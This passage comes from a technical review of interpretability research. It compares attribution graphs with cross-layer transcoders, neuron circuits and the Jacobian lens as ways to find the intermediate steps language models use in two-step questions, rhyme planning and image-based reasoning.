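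The mistake in the toy model replaces a step with a direct connection, so it should cast more doubt on claims that a model skipped a step than on claims that it took one. This is an inference from how the mistake arises, and the researchers didn't measure it. The toy case supports it, since a reader of the CLT's graph would wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the comparisons, but would not infer a step that isn't there.

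In the Dallas graph, Texas appeared as a separate step even though training may have favoured merging it. Swapping Texas for California and other places showed that changing this step changes the answer. The direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is more doubtful. It may be a memorised link, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, but some of it could be a route through Texas that the CLT has compressed. If so, the two-step route matters more than the graph indicates.

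A standard intervention might not reveal such a mistake. Suppose we use constrained patching on both layers to suppress the lookup feature in the original toy model. We subtract everything the feature writes, including the final answer, so i disappears as the graph predicts. This seems to confirm the graph's direct connection, which the model doesn't have. We would discover the mistake only by subtracting what the feature writes to the first layer and letting the second layer run normally. Then i would still disappear, but the graph would predict that it stays at 1.

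This problem could affect several negative findings that relied on a CLT. Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words in about half of their poems, and no representation of the whole word "BOMB" before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote it. Jacopin also used CLTs and found no planning position at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders, so this problem can't explain why they found so little backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets.

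In the toy model, the CLT represents the comparisons but loses their connection to the answer, so a reader could find a real step and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. The direction of the bias also doesn't rule out other errors in a positive finding, such as a wrong label or an intervention that is too strong. Looking for the same steps with a method that doesn't need a transcoder helps with those errors.

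### The Texas step in ordinary neurons

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that circuits built from learned units may reflect the researchers' choice of abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms. To avoid this, the paper trains new models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Researchers who want to understand an existing model can instead trace its original neurons.

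Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. Many used the MLP's output vector, in which each number is a sum of contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead use each neuron's own activation, before the MLP adds the contributions. On a subject–verb agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

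They score a neuron v on a prompt x by

score(v) = v(x) × ∂m/∂v(x)

where m measures the output they want to explain, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". They calculate the derivative in a linearised copy of the model, in which attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity are constants. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the rest had their average activation.

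Every neuron belongs to one layer of the original model, so a circuit of neurons can't merge layers as a CLT can. It also needs no trained dictionary, so it has no error nodes for what a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions about state capitals for the chat version of the same model. For the Dallas question, they kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens and removed 12 by hand, which left 257. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which software had already written. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

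The match is less striking because the researchers knew which groups to look for and used only 23 of the 257 neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is associated with words ending in "un".

The steering results are better evidence. For each group, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states, as we'd expect if it still looked up a capital but no longer had the information about which state to use. Haiku did not name other states' capitals when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features, so the neuron experiment separates the two steps more cleanly.

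One neuron in the "say a capital" group also had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice the normal level, a much milder change than reversing it. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This neuron therefore plays a large part in getting from the state to its capital, but the result is little evidence of how the model gets from the city to the state.

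Scaling neurons that are already active can show that a step matters, but it can't replace Texas with another state. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the Texas step exists than that later steps would use whatever state was put in its place.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, suggests that neurons may also be easier to label than researchers had thought. The team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero in each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one computational role or one that was far more important than the others.

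Given a written description of a neuron, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This is a fairly easy test, because the passages used for comparison were random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their results make a labelled neuron more credible as part of an explanation, but don't show that any particular circuit is complete.

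### Reading out the words a model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It doesn't trace connections between parts of the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

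Suppose h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it will alter the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. The researchers measure these effects with derivatives and average them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers positions t, the same or later positions t′, and about a thousand passages of ordinary text. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

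lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the matrix that turns final-layer vectors into logits. This gives a ranked list of tokens.

If J_ℓ left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens, the older method that Yang and colleagues used to look for bridge entities such as Stevie Wonder. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words the same way the last layer does. Gurnee and colleagues found that it works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens can still find intermediate concepts.

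Averaging over many passages matters because an activation's effect on a single prompt depends partly on what the model is doing there. The average picks out the tendency to say a word across contexts. In one experiment, the researchers added the lens's direction for "lightning" to the model's activations on a user's message that asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model said "lightning" only when it reached the part of its answer that named the thought.

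The lens also gives a direction for each token, which the researchers can use to swap two concepts. They measure how much of the original word's direction and how much of its replacement's are in the activation, then exchange the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it will contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterwards. Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

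This method addresses two objections to the feature experiments. The names come from the model's vocabulary, so no one has to interpret a group of features before the test. A basic swap also uses amounts already present in the activation, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had to reverse features or amplify them many times over.

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens doesn't show which earlier parts of the model a concept came from, while an attribution graph is meant to.

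### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To reach the correct answer, 8, the model first has to work out that the animal is a spider. Using the lens, they found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6.

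They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original bridge entity. The swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Where it failed, the model may have computed the answer another way, or the lens may not have captured how the model represented the entity.

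If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", swapping it for "ant" would partly swap 8 for 6, and could succeed even if the model didn't use "spider" as an intermediate step. To check, the researchers compared swapping the bridge entity (here, "spider") with swapping the answer directly, at different layers. If the first swap worked only because the direction contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the bridge entity took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses it before computing the answer.

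The Texas swaps were tested only on prompts about capitals. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of another country, such as China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed each answer to the one that fits China, which would not happen if the direction merely promoted "Beijing".

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101, or 53%. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was weakly present in the lens. France is also named in these prompts, so the experiment shows that several later steps can use the same representation of a country, but not that they can do so when the model must infer the country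 first.

The researchers then asked whether the lens directions are any better for this purpose than the rest of the model's representation. They calculated a direction for each bridge entity by averaging activations over prompts that imply it with different clues and ask different questions about it. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions can describe and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance.

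Swapping the lens part produced the new answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original value, the rate fell to 6%. So the remainder, which held most of what a probe could read about the bridge entity, had little effect on the answer unless it also changed the much smaller lens part.

They also tested whether models need these directions for two-step questions in general. At each position in a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while performance on tasks such as judging sentiment barely changed. This suggests that the directions are necessary for combining facts, although removing ten concepts at a time removes far more than one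 bridge entity.

In a question about a planet's colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens, a method trained to predict the model's final output, showed "red" from layer 38, with layers numbered on a scale of 0 to 100. That method can make it look as if the model reaches the answer before it identifies the planet. The apparent order of the steps can therefore depend on how researchers read the activations. This doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' finding that answers appeared before bridge entities, because they used a different tool, Patchscopes.

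### A different word with the same rhyme

In the rhyming experiment, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

Both endings rhyme with "night", so a change of rhyme can't explain the result. Changing only the planned word also changed the word before it. This is better evidence of planning for a particular word than Maar and colleagues got by steering between "light" and "night", where they reported only the final word.

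The researchers chose the direction because it tends to make the model say "light", so the change of ending is unsurprising by itself. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative, but it affects just one word, right before the rhyme. "Morning light" is also a common phrase, so the model may have been completing a familiar pair of words. Because the researchers made the swap at every position, the experiment doesn't show that the model relied on what it had stored at the start of the line.

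The researchers compared the lenses on a larger set of couplets. The Jacobian lens was substantially better than the logit lens at finding the planned rhyme from the line break, and the tuned lens found almost none. So the reading of "fight" was not a chance result from one poem. But the comparison doesn't show how often a planned word shapes the line, and the published change in wording comes from a single couplet.

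### When the first clue is an image

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their method reads both the network that processes the image and the language model that receives its output. Both readings use the language model's vocabulary, so the researchers can follow a concept such as "bicycle" from a patch of a photograph to the point just before the answer.

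Image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, so they would dominate a simple average. Huang and Wang therefore give image tokens, text tokens and formatting tokens equal total weight when building the lens for the language model. They also represent a concept by a set of tokens instead of only its name, which may help with concepts that no single token captures well.

They report that changing a concept inside a model could redirect its answers to multi-step questions about images, and that the effect generally grew when they used larger sets of tokens. The general pattern appeared in several families of models. With an image, the prompt need not name the first object, so the model can't rely on a memorised link between a word in the question and a word in the answer. But it may link the object's appearance directly to a fact about it, so swapping concepts is still needed to show that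 the model uses the concept in between.

### What agreement between methods adds

The three ways of finding intermediate steps in text models have different weaknesses:

| | Attribution graph with a CLT | Neuron circuit | Jacobian lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it finds | Features from a trained dictionary | The model's own MLP neurons | A direction for each token in the vocabulary |
| Can merge steps from different layers | Yes | No | No, since it reads one layer at a time |
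| Where the labels come from | Mostly people | Software, then selection by people | The model's vocabulary |
| Shows connections between steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treats attention patterns as fixed | Yes | Yes, when tracing | Not by default |

Different methods all find intermediate steps, and changing those steps gives the expected answers. That would be quite a coincidence if each method produced false steps for a different reason, so steps like Texas are unlikely to be just a by-product of training a CLT. The evidence is strongest for questions about familiar facts, where researchers have also swapped the bridge entity and seen the answer change to match.

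The agreement doesn't confirm the details of the original graph. Arora and colleagues studied Llama, and Gurnee and colleagues studied newer Claude models, so neither tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. Their results show that other models take similar steps on similar questions. All three methods also assume that directions in the model's activations can represent concepts, and they use linear approximations to choose what to examine or change. All three could miss a computation that doesn't fit these assumptions.

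The studies are not fully independent either. Several researchers, including Ameisen and Lindsey, worked on both the original graphs and the Jacobian lens. Arora and colleagues are a separate team, but they chose the Dallas question because of the earlier result and sorted neurons with that result's groups in mind. This was a sensible way to check a known finding but less likely to reveal a completely different explanation.

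Even when the methods identify the same step, they don't establish how much of the answer depends on it. A concept swap can succeed while a direct link to the original answer is still active, and the Jacobian lens can't show that link. To measure how much the answer depends on the step and how much on the direct link, researchers would need to apply these methods to the same model and prompts, and break connections between layers as well as change concepts. Gemma 2 2B would be a practical model to start with because both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders already exist for it, and they have produced conflicting accounts of how it completes a sentence.
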